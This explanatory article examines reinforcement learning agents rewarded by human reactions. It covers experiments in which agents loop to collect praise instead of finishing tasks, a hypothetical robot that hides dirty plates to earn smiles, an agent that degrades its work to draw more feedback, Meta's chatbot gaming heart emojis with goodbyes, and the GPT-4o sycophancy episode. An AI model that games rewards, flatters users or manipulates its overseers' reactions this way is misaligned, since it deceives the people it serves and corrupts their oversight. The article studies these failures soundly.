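# Adding a Human's Reactions to an Agent's Reward: How It Can Teach the Agent to Influence the Person Instead of Doing the Task

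## How a person's reactions became part of an agent's reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward that goes up when things go well. In most textbook problems, the designer writes a rule that computes the reward from the task, such as a point for winning or a penalty for crashing. Since the early 2000s, researchers have also built agents that get some or all of their reward from a person who is watching. The person smiles, frowns, presses a key or says "good", and software turns the reaction into a score. In many of these designs, the agent adds that score to the reward it earns from the task.

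Designers add a person's reactions to the reward to help the agent learn the task. But people smile for many reasons besides good work, so an agent rewarded for smiles can earn reward by making people smile without doing the task. The resulting failures range from a robot that works slowly to get applause to one that tries to improve its owner's mood instead of doing the housework.

### Reward, return and the combined reward

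Suppose a household robot's job is to clear the table after dinner. At each moment the robot is in some state (where it stands and which plates remain) and takes an action, such as moving left or lifting a plate. The action leads to a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule that selects an action in each state. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to get more reward.

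The agent does not maximize the next reward alone. It maximizes the return, the total reward it expects over time, with later reward usually counting for less. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula, which in simplified notation reads:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. With γ close to 1, the agent will go through many unrewarded steps to reach a reward at the end. Suppose the robot gets 10 points when it puts the last plate in the dishwasher and nothing before that. If it does this with its fifth action and γ is 0.9, the 10 points are worth 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6, at the start.

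Those 10 points are environmental reward: reward computed from the state of the task. A social signal is a reaction of the observer (the person who watches or uses the agent) that software has turned into a number, for instance +1 for a smile and −1 for a frown. The simplest way to use both is to add them:

r = r_env + w·h

where r_env is the environmental reward, h is the social signal, and w is a weight that the designer chooses. The sum r is the combined reward. If the observer smiles at the robot's third action and w is 2, the smile adds 0.9² × 2, or about 1.6 points, to the return at the start. It also arrives two actions before the dishwasher points do, which is why it can help. The robot gets some indication that it is on the right track without having to finish the job first.

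The weight also sets how much a smile is worth relative to the task. With w = 2, five smiles add as much reward as one cleared table, before discounting. The formula counts smiles as reward in their own right, rather than only as hints. A standard learning algorithm receives only the total reward at each step, with no record of how much came from the task and how much from the person.

### Why designers wanted the extra signal

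The main practical problem is that task rewards are often sparse. A robot that begins by acting at random may take thousands of steps before it happens to load a whole dishwasher, and until then every reward is zero. Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, surveyed work on physical robots that interact with people and found that most of it used some form of human feedback or guidance. They write that immediate reward from a human teacher can reduce the number of interactions needed for training, which matters especially when each interaction takes up a person's time and wears out the robot's hardware.

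Some goals are also hard to program. For example, it is much harder to write code that checks whether a robot was pleasant to have around during dinner than code that checks whether a table is clear. Akalin and Loutfi point out that people sometimes cannot explain their own behaviour in social situations, which leaves a programmer little to write down, and that writing rules by hand becomes laborious as users' needs change.

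Another advantage of facial expressions is that people make them anyway. According to Li and colleagues, several studies found that people who train an agent by pressing keys give plenty of feedback early on and very little later. Someone who has stopped pressing keys may still smile or wince at what the agent does.

The earliest systems used cruder signals. Li and colleagues credit a team led by Charles Isbell with the first software agent to learn from both reward and punishment by people. The agent, Cobot, ran in a text-based virtual world, where it learned from users' typed "reward" and "punish" commands when to take actions such as proposing a topic of conversation. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, roboticists at MIT, later built an agent that maximized the discounted sum of human and environmental reward. It learned faster with the human reward than without it.

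### Broekens's experiment with a human face

Joost Broekens, then a doctoral student at Leiden University, added a person's live facial expressions to a simulated robot's reward. The person communicated approval or disapproval through these expressions alone. The experiment was one of several on emotion and learning in his thesis, *Affect and Learning* (Broekens, 2007).

The robot had to solve a standard reinforcement learning task, finding its way around a simple map in a continuous version of a grid world. In one condition it learned from environmental reward only. In the other, a person watched the robot while software analysed the person's expressions in real time. Positive expressions became extra reward and negative ones became punishment. According to Li and colleagues, each expression corresponded to a fixed number, which the program added to the environmental reward. Software had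 difficulty reading faces at the time, so the observer wore nine stickers to help it recognize expressions.

The robot with an observer learned its task significantly faster than the robot without one. This is not very surprising, because an observer who can see where the robot should go gives it information that it would otherwise have to discover on its own.

Broekens measured how fast the robot learned. His comparison cannot show what a robot would do if it could earn smiles without making progress, or whether the observer's expressions would keep their meaning over months of use. The simulated robot could also only move around a map, so it had few ways to influence the observer. Broekens's thesis also covers other experiments, including some in which an artificial emotional signal controlled how much the agent explored. From all of them, he concludes that affect can help learning "in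 some cases".

### People do not give reward the way the algorithm assumes

Most systems before Broekens's thesis treated a person's input as just another reward from the environment, but there was already evidence against this assumption by the time he wrote it. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal tested the assumption in their 2006 paper *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*.

In a video game called Sophie's Kitchen, 18 people trained a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. They could guide Sophie only by dragging the mouse to send a reward between −1 and +1. They could do this at any moment, and the reward could be about the situation in general or a particular object. The instructions described these messages as feedback. Participants earned between $5 and $10 depending on how much of the cake Sophie could finish alone, which gave them a financial incentive to teach well.

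Many of them used the reward to give directions. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it sat on the shelf, which makes sense only as a suggestion that Sophie pick it up next. The algorithm could not interpret suggestions, so it credited the reward to what Sophie had just done. People also gave more positive rewards than negative ones, with an average of 69.8% above zero. Most participants already did this in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so good performance does not explain it. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage her, felt bad about punishing her, or gave up on punishment because she did not visibly react to it.

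Participants also changed how they taught as they formed an impression of the learner. The ratio of rewards to actions rose over the first three quarters of training, apparently because people noticed that their feedback was working. Li and colleagues describe a decline in key-press studies, but in both cases people's feedback changed over time. In the textbook setup, reward is a fixed function of the state, the action and the next state. The social signal h also depends on the observer's mood, patience and beliefs about the robot, all of which change during training.

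All but one of the 18 participants still succeeded in teaching Sophie the task. But a program that treats every message as a grade for the last action will misinterpret many of them.

Broekens came to a similar view in a later encyclopedia entry, *Robot Learning from Feedback*, which lists adding human reward to environmental reward as one option among several. Another is to treat the person's feedback as an estimate of all the reward still to come, which is closer to how someone uses praise to mean "keep going that way". Broekens writes that human feedback "cannot simply be equated with reward" and gives the example of a cleaning robot that breaks a vase and then sees its owner's anger. The robot has to work out whether the anger is meant for it and what to change as a result.

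Telling people that an agent will learn from their facial expressions can also change those expressions. Li and colleagues had 561 visitors to the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, train an agent to play a version of the video game Super Mario. They told some of the visitors that the agent would learn from their expressions as well as their key presses, although it used only the key presses. Those visitors tended to exaggerate their expressions, and a model trained on the recordings could then predict their key presses more accurately. Exaggerated expressions help a designer because they are easier to read, but they are also partly put on for the agent.

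### A robot that learned to get laughs

In some systems, the person's reaction is the whole reward. In *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot*, Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018) programmed a small robot at Augsburg University to tell jokes, make funny faces and play sounds, and to learn which of these amused the person in front of it. The system used a webcam to estimate the probability that the person was smiling and a microphone to estimate the probability that they were laughing. It averaged each probability from the punchline to the end of the action, and the reward was the mean of the two averages.

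The robot tried each category of action once. After that, it chose at random one time in ten and otherwise chose the category with the highest estimated value. Twenty-four students each had two sessions of 25 actions, one with the learning robot and one with a robot that chose at random. The order of the sessions varied between students.

The results are mixed. Across both sessions, Weber and colleagues report no difference in amusement between the two versions, although their p-value (.022) would normally indicate one. After noticing that the order of the sessions mattered, they analyzed the first session alone. In that session, the 12 people who had the learning robot were significantly more amused than the 12 who had the random one, with a large effect size of 0.87. The early impression lasted into the second session. People who had begun with the learning robot stayed amused by the second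 robot's random jokes, while those who had begun with the random robot were less amused by the one that adapted to them.

The learning robot settled on certain jokes and repeated them, and some participants found the random robot funnier, probably because it varied its material more. Some laughs also came too late to be measured because the listener needed a moment to get the joke. So even when the robot's only job was to make people laugh, the laughter it measured didn't fully match how funny people found it.

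### The additive form in 2026

Designers still add the two rewards together, but the human part now often comes from a reward model, a learned program that predicts the reaction or rating a person would give. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used one to train a simulated off-road robot. They add the environmental reward to λ_H times the predicted human reward, which is the combined reward with λ_H in place of w.

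Nayak and colleagues collected 350 human comparisons to build the reward model. In each, an annotator watched two clips of a robot crossing the same terrain, chose the better one, and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The model scores every step of a clip and adds up the scores, with later steps counting for less. If the totals for two clips are R_A and R_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip A is σ(R_A − R_B), where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices. They then froze the model and let the robot learn from the sum.

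With environmental reward alone, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 67.5% of test runs. Adding the human reward at weight λ_H = 0.2 raised this to 77.5%. These figures come from only four test scenes, and the benefit depended heavily on how the team trained the reward model. In a separate comparison at the same weight, a model trained on preferences alone gave a success rate of 65.0%, no better than using no human reward. Adding a penalty for large or jumpy scores raised the rate to 81.7%. This is partly because comparisons show only which clip people prefer, so many different step-by-step scores fit the same choices, and the robot optimizes whichever set the training produced.

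Freezing the model also removes the person from training, so the robot cannot influence anyone's reactions while it learns, as it could if its reward came from smiles read live from a person's face.

### Where the sum can go wrong

The household robot can learn the wrong behavior even when the observer's reactions are sincere. Suppose she smiles each time it carries a plate to the dishwasher. The smiles stop once the table is clear, so finishing ends that source of reward. If the robot can put a plate back and carry it over again, and she keeps smiling, the extra smiles may add up to more than the 10 points for finishing, even if each one is a fair response to the plate in front of her. The bias toward positive feedback that Thomaz and colleagues measured makes such loops, known as positive circuits, more likely.

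A different problem arises when the reaction no longer reflects the quality of the work. The observer may smile at a table that looks clear because the dirty plates are hidden in a cupboard. The robot may also discover that making a funny face is enough to get a smile. That would count as success for the Augsburg robot, but it would let a robot meant to clear a table collect the social signal without doing its task. Chatbots can have the same problem, since users may approve of an answer because it flatters them. Broekens mentions a museum tour guide robot that learned from the number of people around it, which may rise because the tour is good or because rain has brought more people into the museum.

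The third failure is that the robot can raise its return by changing the observer's mood and expectations, which h depends on, instead of its work. For example, it could get her used to so little that any clean plate delights her. Li and colleagues describe a similar case, an experiment in which Bradley Knox and others programmed an agent to behave worse whenever its trainer's feedback slowed down. The agent drew more feedback from its trainers but performed worse on the task. An agent that earns reward from feedback could in principle learn the same behaviour by trial and error. If the change in the person lasts, as the first impressions in Augsburg did, it can keep raising the agent's reward in every later interaction, and an agent with a high discount factor will value that later reward almost as much as immediate reward.

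## When collecting praise pays more than finishing the task

The household robot that keeps carrying the same plate back and forth can collect praise without deceiving its owner or changing her standards. Simple arithmetic shows when this earns more reward than finishing the job.

### A worked example

Suppose the robot is holding the last plate, one step from the dishwasher. Loading the plate earns 100 points of environmental reward plus one smile. It also ends the episode, meaning a single run of the task. The robot can instead step back, which gets no reaction, and then step forward again, which gets a smile. Each smile adds w points to the combined reward.

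If the robot loads the plate immediately, its return is 100 + w. If it steps back and forth forever, it earns nothing for the first action, w for the second, nothing for the third, and so on. With discounting, that comes to:

γw + γ³w + γ⁵w + … = w·γ/(1 − γ²)

Looping wins when this is more than 100 + w. How big a smile that takes depends heavily on the discount factor:

| Discount factor γ | Return from looping | Smile needed for looping to win |
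|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 49.7w | more than about 2.05 points |
| 0.9 | 4.74w | more than about 26.8 points |
| 0.75 | 1.71w | more than 140 points |
| 0.6 | 0.94w | no smile is large enough |

At γ = 0.99, a smile worth about a fiftieth of the task's reward is enough to keep the robot from ever finishing. At γ = 0.6, all the later smiles together are worth less than the one smile the robot gets for finishing now. At γ = 1, where later reward counts in full, any smile, however small, is enough to keep the robot from finishing, because the total reward from smiles grows without limit.

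The robot also has no reason to collect a few smiles and then finish. After each trip it is back in the same place with the same choice, so if the first trip was worth making, the next one is too. A deadline would change this. If the episode ends after 50 actions and the robot can track how many are left, it can keep looping until it has just enough left to load the plate, and the owner has to wait until then for a clean table.

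Frowns prevent the loop only if they are strong enough. If the owner's frown at each step back is half as strong as her smile at each step forward, the threshold at γ = 0.99 rises only from about 2.05 points to about 4.2. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) call any repeatable loop that brings more praise than blame on each pass a "positive circuit".

Such loops also occur without a human observer. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles because it earned reward for riding towards its goal and lost nothing for riding away.

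### Extra rewards that cannot create loops

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which extra rewards a designer can safely add to a task. Their paper, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, deals with shaping, the practice of rewarding progress so that an agent learns faster. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might measure how close the job is to completion. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the extra reward is:

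F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that if the extra reward has this form, adding it doesn't change which policies are best. In a task that ends, the finished state must also have a potential of zero. They also proved that for any extra reward without this form, there is some environment and some task reward for which adding it makes a wrong policy the best one. A designer who uses such a reward therefore has no general guarantee, though it may still be harmless in some environments.

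The first part follows from adding up the extra rewards along any path the agent might take:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the later terms cancel in the same way. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent started. Every policy therefore gets the same bonus or penalty, including one that goes in circles, so the task reward alone determines which policy is best.

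For her reactions to fit this form at γ = 0.99, the robot's owner could still give a smile worth w for the step forward and another for loading the plate, but she would have to frown with a strength of about 0.97w each time the robot stepped back. (The potentials are 0 when the job is done, −w next to the dishwasher and −1.99w one step further away.) Starting next to the dishwasher, stepping back and forth forever would then add w to the return. Finishing would also add w, so the 100 points for the task would make finishing the better choice.

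People are unlikely to react this way on their own. The owner would have to punish every backward step almost exactly as much as she rewarded the forward one, and the exact amount depends on a discount factor she doesn't know. Her reaction would have to depend only on where the robot was and where it is now, not on her mood or how many times she had seen the same thing. People also tend to give more praise than blame, as Sophie's trainers did.

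### Training with human reward alone

Knox and Stone checked for this tendency in data from two of their earlier studies. In one, 27 people trained agents to play Tetris. In the other, 19 trained agents on mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car must drive back and forth between two hills until it can reach the top of one. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game gave more praise than punishment.

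Knox and Stone then tested how this affects an agent that plans ahead. In their experiments the trainer was the only source of reward, so there was no equivalent of the 100 points for finishing. The results therefore show how easily human praise creates loops, but not how large a task reward would have to be to outweigh them.

The first experiment reused the reward models that software had built from the key presses of the 19 mountain-car trainers, one model per trainer. Knox and Stone let new agents learn from each model for 4,000 episodes, at 15 discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. An episode ended when the car reached the top or after 400 steps. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, with the car failing to reach the top within 400 steps. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 models did.

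For all 19 models, the agent collected more predicted praise per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0 but did the task worse, so its poor performance was not a failure to learn. Knox and Stone watched the agents trained on five of the models at γ = 1, and each one kept repeating roughly the same circuit. The agents trained at γ = 1 also drove well for varying lengths of time before their performance collapsed, so a designer who tested one early could have concluded that it had learned the task.

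The trainers in this data had been working with agents that maximized only the next reward, and they may have adapted their feedback to that. So in a second experiment, Knox and Stone had people train an agent live at the discount factor being tested. The agent had to find its way through a 30-square grid to water, which took at least 19 moves. Participants recruited online were told to teach the robot to find the water as fast as possible, pressing one key for reward (+1) and another for punishment (−1). Training stopped once the agent had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

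The agent's program, VI-TAMER, kept updating a model of the trainer's reward and recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per move. This made its behaviour nearly optimal for its current model, so if the agent failed to reach the water, poor planning was unlikely to be the cause.

Knox and Stone randomly assigned participants to discount factors (γ) of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1. After exclusions, these groups had 10, 8, 10, 7 and 7 people. Agents did worse as the discount factor rose. Significantly fewer reached the water all five times at γ = 0.9 (p = .03) and γ = 1 (p = .0006) than at γ = 0, but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not significant. At each discount factor, the agents that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than any agent that did.

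Of the 42 reward models from this training, 35 (83.3%) contained at least one positive circuit, so those trainers' agents would never finish the task if they planned with γ = 1. A preview in the 2014 article gives 86.6%, but its results section and the first report of the experiment, Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, both give 35 of 42. Even among trainers who gave more punishment than praise, half had created a circuit, since a single loop with more praise than punishment is enough.

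Some trainers adapted to high discount factors by giving more negative reward. At γ = 0, every trainer gave mostly positive reward, whereas at γ = 0.99 and γ = 1, most trainers gave mostly negative reward. One participant in the γ = 0.9 group reported that the agent hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. But the agents with high discount factors still did worst, so the trainers' adjustments were usually too small or came too late.

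The experiment may also explain why earlier designers often chose low discount factors for agents trained by people. Discount factors in ordinary reinforcement learning are rarely below 0.9, but Knox and Stone found that systems trained by people mostly used lower ones, such as 0.7 for Cobot and 0.75 for Thomaz and Breazeal's agent. Nobody had remarked on this pattern before. At these values, a smile in the worked example above would have to be worth more than the task to start a loop.

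### Restarting the task instead of ending it

These agents are discouraged from finishing partly because the praise stops when they do. Knox and Stone removed that penalty by making the task continuing, so when the agent reached the water, it went straight back to the start and kept receiving praise.

The same change would fix the worked example. Suppose the robot gets a smile for every step towards the dishwasher and starts on a new plate, worth another 100 points, as soon as it has loaded the last one. Doing the job then earns more reward than stepping back and forth at any discount factor below 1, because it brings a smile at every step plus 100 points per plate, while stepping back and forth brings a smile only at every second step.

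Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment in this form with 107 participants after exclusions. The agents did about equally well at every discount factor below 1, and those with γ = 0.99 fully succeeded most often. At discount factors up to 0.9, more praise was now associated with better performance instead of worse.

Knox and Stone also found a reason to want agents that plan ahead. An agent that considers only the next reward can learn which moves its trainer likes without learning the goal those moves serve. Of the 19 agents that had fully succeeded at a discount factor of γ = 0.99, 18 could find the water from all ten squares off the usual route. With that route blocked, 9 of the 19 found another way. Only one of the 14 successful agents at γ = 0.9 did, and none did at lower discount factors.

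The continuing version's success depended on its world being very small. No program can recalculate every state of a real household 40 times per move, so practical agents mostly update nearby states. Knox and Stone tested a planner of this kind and found that praise kept the agent near squares it had already visited. All squares started with a value of zero and most feedback was positive, so familiar squares soon looked better than unvisited ones. The median agent took 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. With this planner, the continuing version did no better overall than the one that ended at the water.

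In mountain car, agents performed better at every discount factor from 0.3 up when the task was continuing instead of episodic. Performance still fell steadily as the discount factor rose above 0.7, and it was especially poor above 0.9. For current applications, Knox and Stone recommend using agents that give little weight to later reward.

Trainers could avoid positive circuits by giving only punishment, since the agent would then hurry to end the episode. To test what happens when the episode can also end the wrong way, Knox and Stone added a pit closer to the start than the water, so an agent that gets only punishment would do best to head for the pit. In this version too, VI-TAMER did better when the task was continuing. When the task ended at the water or the pit, the weaker planner outperformed VI-TAMER, and Knox and Stone suspect the reason is that it was worse at finding positive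 circuits. A better planner can therefore make the problem worse if the reward stays the same.

### Praise as a message

A trainer who noticed a loop could break it by praising less or punishing more. Whether people do this depends on what they think praise is for. They may intend it as a reward the learner will try to get more of (reinforcement) or as a way of telling the learner which actions are correct (communication).

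Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue on theoretical grounds that praise works best as communication. They give the example of a student whose mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences. After he graduates, the mentor stops reading his work. If the praise had been only a reward to collect, the student would have no reason to keep writing that way. People often do keep writing that way, which suggests they took the praise as information about good writing.

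Loops can help test whether a teacher means praise as information or as reward, because they do no harm to a learner that treats it as information. In the 2015 paper *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues asked people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without walking through the garden. The map had nine squares, and the correct route took four moves. Participants responded to each move on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

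In the first experiment, 39 people each saw 24 different dogs make one move each, covering every possible move. The researchers then used each person's feedback to add up what a single dog would earn by walking most of the path, cutting back through the garden to the start and beginning again. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants, with an average of +1.20 per round. About nine in ten said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback at all, so a belief that dogs mind scolding more than they enjoy praise does not explain the positive totals.

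Participants mostly followed one of two patterns. Seventeen rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 rewarded any move that kept the dog on the path, even if it led away from the house, so a dog could earn praise just by walking back and forth. Only one person gave feedback that would suit a learner trying to maximize reward.

In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight game days. The researchers had programmed the dog in advance to improve, and on the last day it walked the loop. By then the participants had seen it do the task perfectly for two days. They had started to give smaller rewards for correct moves, but 24 of the 37 still gave the loop a positive total reward.

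*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) extended this work. When the dog performed perfectly for seven days before walking the loop, the average total for the loop fell to +0.19, not significantly different from zero. So people do gradually wean a learner off praise once it has mastered the task, but a learner that has already found a loop never reaches that point.

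The most direct test of whether teachers correct loops used dogs that actually learned from the feedback. Ho and his team ran three experiments with 180 people each and assigned every participant to one of six learning programs. Four tried to maximize reward, and two treated feedback as evidence about which behaviour the teacher wanted. Training lasted ten game days of at most ten moves each, and the team told participants that their bonus would depend on how well the learner did alone afterwards.

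Participants taught all six programs to stay on the path, but only the two that treated feedback as evidence consistently learned to go into the house. The reward-maximizing dogs tended to walk around on the path collecting praise. The results were similar when the dogs never made random moves, and when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet.

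Ho and colleagues found no sign that teachers gave less reward for correct moves to the dogs that exploited those rewards. In one experiment, the programs that planned ahead using a map of the garden got slightly more reward than those that learned by trial and error, although the planners were better at exploiting loops. The teachers could have succeeded with different rewards, since in simulations all six programs learned the task from a fixed scheme that gave a large reward for entering the house and punished steps backward or into the garden.

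This seems to conflict with Knox and Stone's finding that trainers became more negative when their agents planned further ahead, but the two studies measured different things. Knox and Stone compared all the praise and punishment each trainer gave, while Ho and colleagues looked at rewards for correct moves, which can stay the same even if a teacher punishes other moves more. Knox and Stone's trainers also had up to 300 steps to notice a problem, three times as many as the dog trainers. In both studies, any corrections people made were usually not enough.

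Someone who lives with a robot for months would have far longer to notice the looping. The virtual dogs also were not designed to save effort, and their only reward for reaching the house came from the teacher. An incentive to save effort or a separate reward for reaching the house would make looping less attractive. Ho and colleagues conclude that programs that interpret feedback as a signal better match how people teach.

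### Rewarding a promising position

Praise that is meant as a message can be about the future. An owner may smile at a robot next to the dishwasher because it is about to finish its task. In reinforcement learning terms, she is judging the state's value, which is the return the agent can expect from that point on. Adding her smile to the reward therefore rewards the agent for being close to success, even if it never finishes.

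*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly this can go with a three-state example. The first state gives no reward, and each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε. Success takes the agent to a stepping stone, where it loses 1 point per step. From there the agent can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the first state. The task never ends, and the agent tries to maximize its average reward per step.

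Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. Going round properly takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. Staying on the stepping stone earns −1 per step, the worst average possible. But the stepping stone is a very good place to be, because the goal is one move away. An observer who saw the agent arrive there after a long wait would have good reason to be pleased.

Now suppose her approval enters the reward, so that the stepping stone gives +5 instead of −1. Going round properly earns 105 points in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying put earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays on the stepping stone forever, which is the worst possible result under the true reward. Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for their example. If the reward mixes in even a small fixed share of value, the policy that maximizes the mixed reward is the worst one under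 the true reward, provided M is large enough and ε is small enough.

Making the task continuing does not help here, because the task is already continuing. It helped in Knox and Stone's grid because reaching the water returned the agent to a route where it could immediately earn more praise. In the three-state example, the agent waits a long time for its next reward after reaching the goal, but it can collect the stepping stone's reward at every step.

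Reward models can pick up the same error from people's choices. The method that Nayak and colleagues used for their off-road robot assumes that people prefer the clip with more total reward. But people may also consider how well placed the agent is when the clip ends. Suppose they judge this way, each comparison is between two single moves from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states together. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the learned reward then equals the value of each state plus a constant. With longer clips, the model learns a mixture of reward and value.

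These proofs cover a simple case. Marklund and colleagues expect that their definition, an exact weighted average of reward and value, is too strict to hold in real settings, and they leave a more general theorem to future work. They identify two features that make an environment vulnerable: a high-reward state that the agent can't visit often, and a promising but unrewarding state where it can spend much of its time.

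The shaping theorem gives a designer another way to use the observer's judgements of value. If Φ(s) is her estimate of a state's value, then γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) rewards the agent when its prospects improve and penalizes it when they get worse. The agent would get a bonus for reaching the stepping stone but nothing extra for staying there. This requires a record of how good she thinks each state is, which software that reads her smiles as they happen does not provide.

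## When a reaction stops tracking good work

If the household robot hides the dirty plates in a cupboard, its owner smiles just as she would if it had loaded the dishwasher, because she sees a clear table either way. A robot trained on her smiles learns which behaviour makes her smile, and that may have little to do with whether the plates are clean.

The owner doesn't change in this example. She already smiled at clear tables before the robot arrived, when a clear table nearly always meant clean plates, and the robot exploits that habit.

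### How training breaks a reliable signal

A reaction can be an accurate guide to good work until an agent starts learning from it. Suppose that before training, the robot leaves the table dirty 90% of the time, cleans up properly 9% of the time and hides the plates 1% of the time. The owner smiles when she sees a clear table, so nine out of ten of her smiles follow proper cleaning. But she smiles a little more when the robot hides the plates, because the table is clear sooner. That smile is worth 3 points, compared with 2 for proper cleaning and 0 for a dirty table.

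Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when training maximizes reward but also penalizes the agent for straying from its original behaviour. Developers often train chatbots on human ratings this way. In the ideal case, the result is:

new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

Here β sets how hard the training pushes for reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the robot, this gives:

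| Training pressure β | Table left dirty | Properly cleaned | Plates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 3 | under 1% | 31% | 69% |

A little training, at β = 1, makes the robot clean up properly four times as often as before. As β rises, the extra point for hiding plates matters more, and at β = 3 fewer than a third of the clear tables are really clean. The owner smiles almost every time, so nobody could detect the problem from the smiles alone. A designer who had checked the smiles before training would have found them 90% accurate.

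Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with e^(β × reward) in the agent's actions before training. They mainly study chatbots that agree with a user's false beliefs, but the theorem covers any behaviour, including hiding plates.

### Meta's heart reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn the heart emojis that users can attach to its replies. About one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The team chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still use the chatbot in the second week. This correlation was stronger for hearts than for thumbs-up, but it doesn't show that earning more hearts would make people stay.

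The team first built a reward model to predict hearts. They trained it on a million conversations from real use, selected so that 10% had a heart. The model estimated the probability that a reply would get a heart, given the reply, the user's latest message and up to ten turns of conversation. It scored a reply that had received a heart above one that had not about 85% of the time.

The reward model also seemed to predict how users would react to a new chatbot. Across ten earlier versions, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. But Meta had not directly trained any of those versions to earn hearts, so this test is like checking the owner's smiles before the robot starts learning from them. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to replies that rightly refused a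 request.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. The helpfulness and safety rewards came from models of expert annotators' judgements, so neither was strictly an environmental reward. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the training mixed three tasks instead of adding three scores for every reply. The chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the best-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

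Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations on test prompts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is clear, but the smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These are drops in the helpfulness model's scores, and the team did not ask users how helpful they found the replies.

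The goodbyes arose because users often closed a good conversation by giving a heart to the chatbot's last message. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The reward model learned to associate goodbyes with hearts, so the chatbot could earn reward by saying goodbye without having a good conversation first. One reply that scored well on predicted hearts answered a user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline did.

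But goodbyes probably explain only a small part of the increase in hearts. At a weight of 0.3, the chatbot received about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies and said "bye" in about 2,080 more of them. If each of those goodbyes had doubled the usual one-in-a-thousand chance of a heart, they would have added only about two hearts. Much of the rest may have come from a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where some users may have wanted a warmer reply, so not all the extra hearts indicate failure.

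### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a more public failure with ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising a user when accuracy or good judgement calls for something else.

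OpenAI explained what went wrong in a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and, among other changes, altered how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes they together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem.

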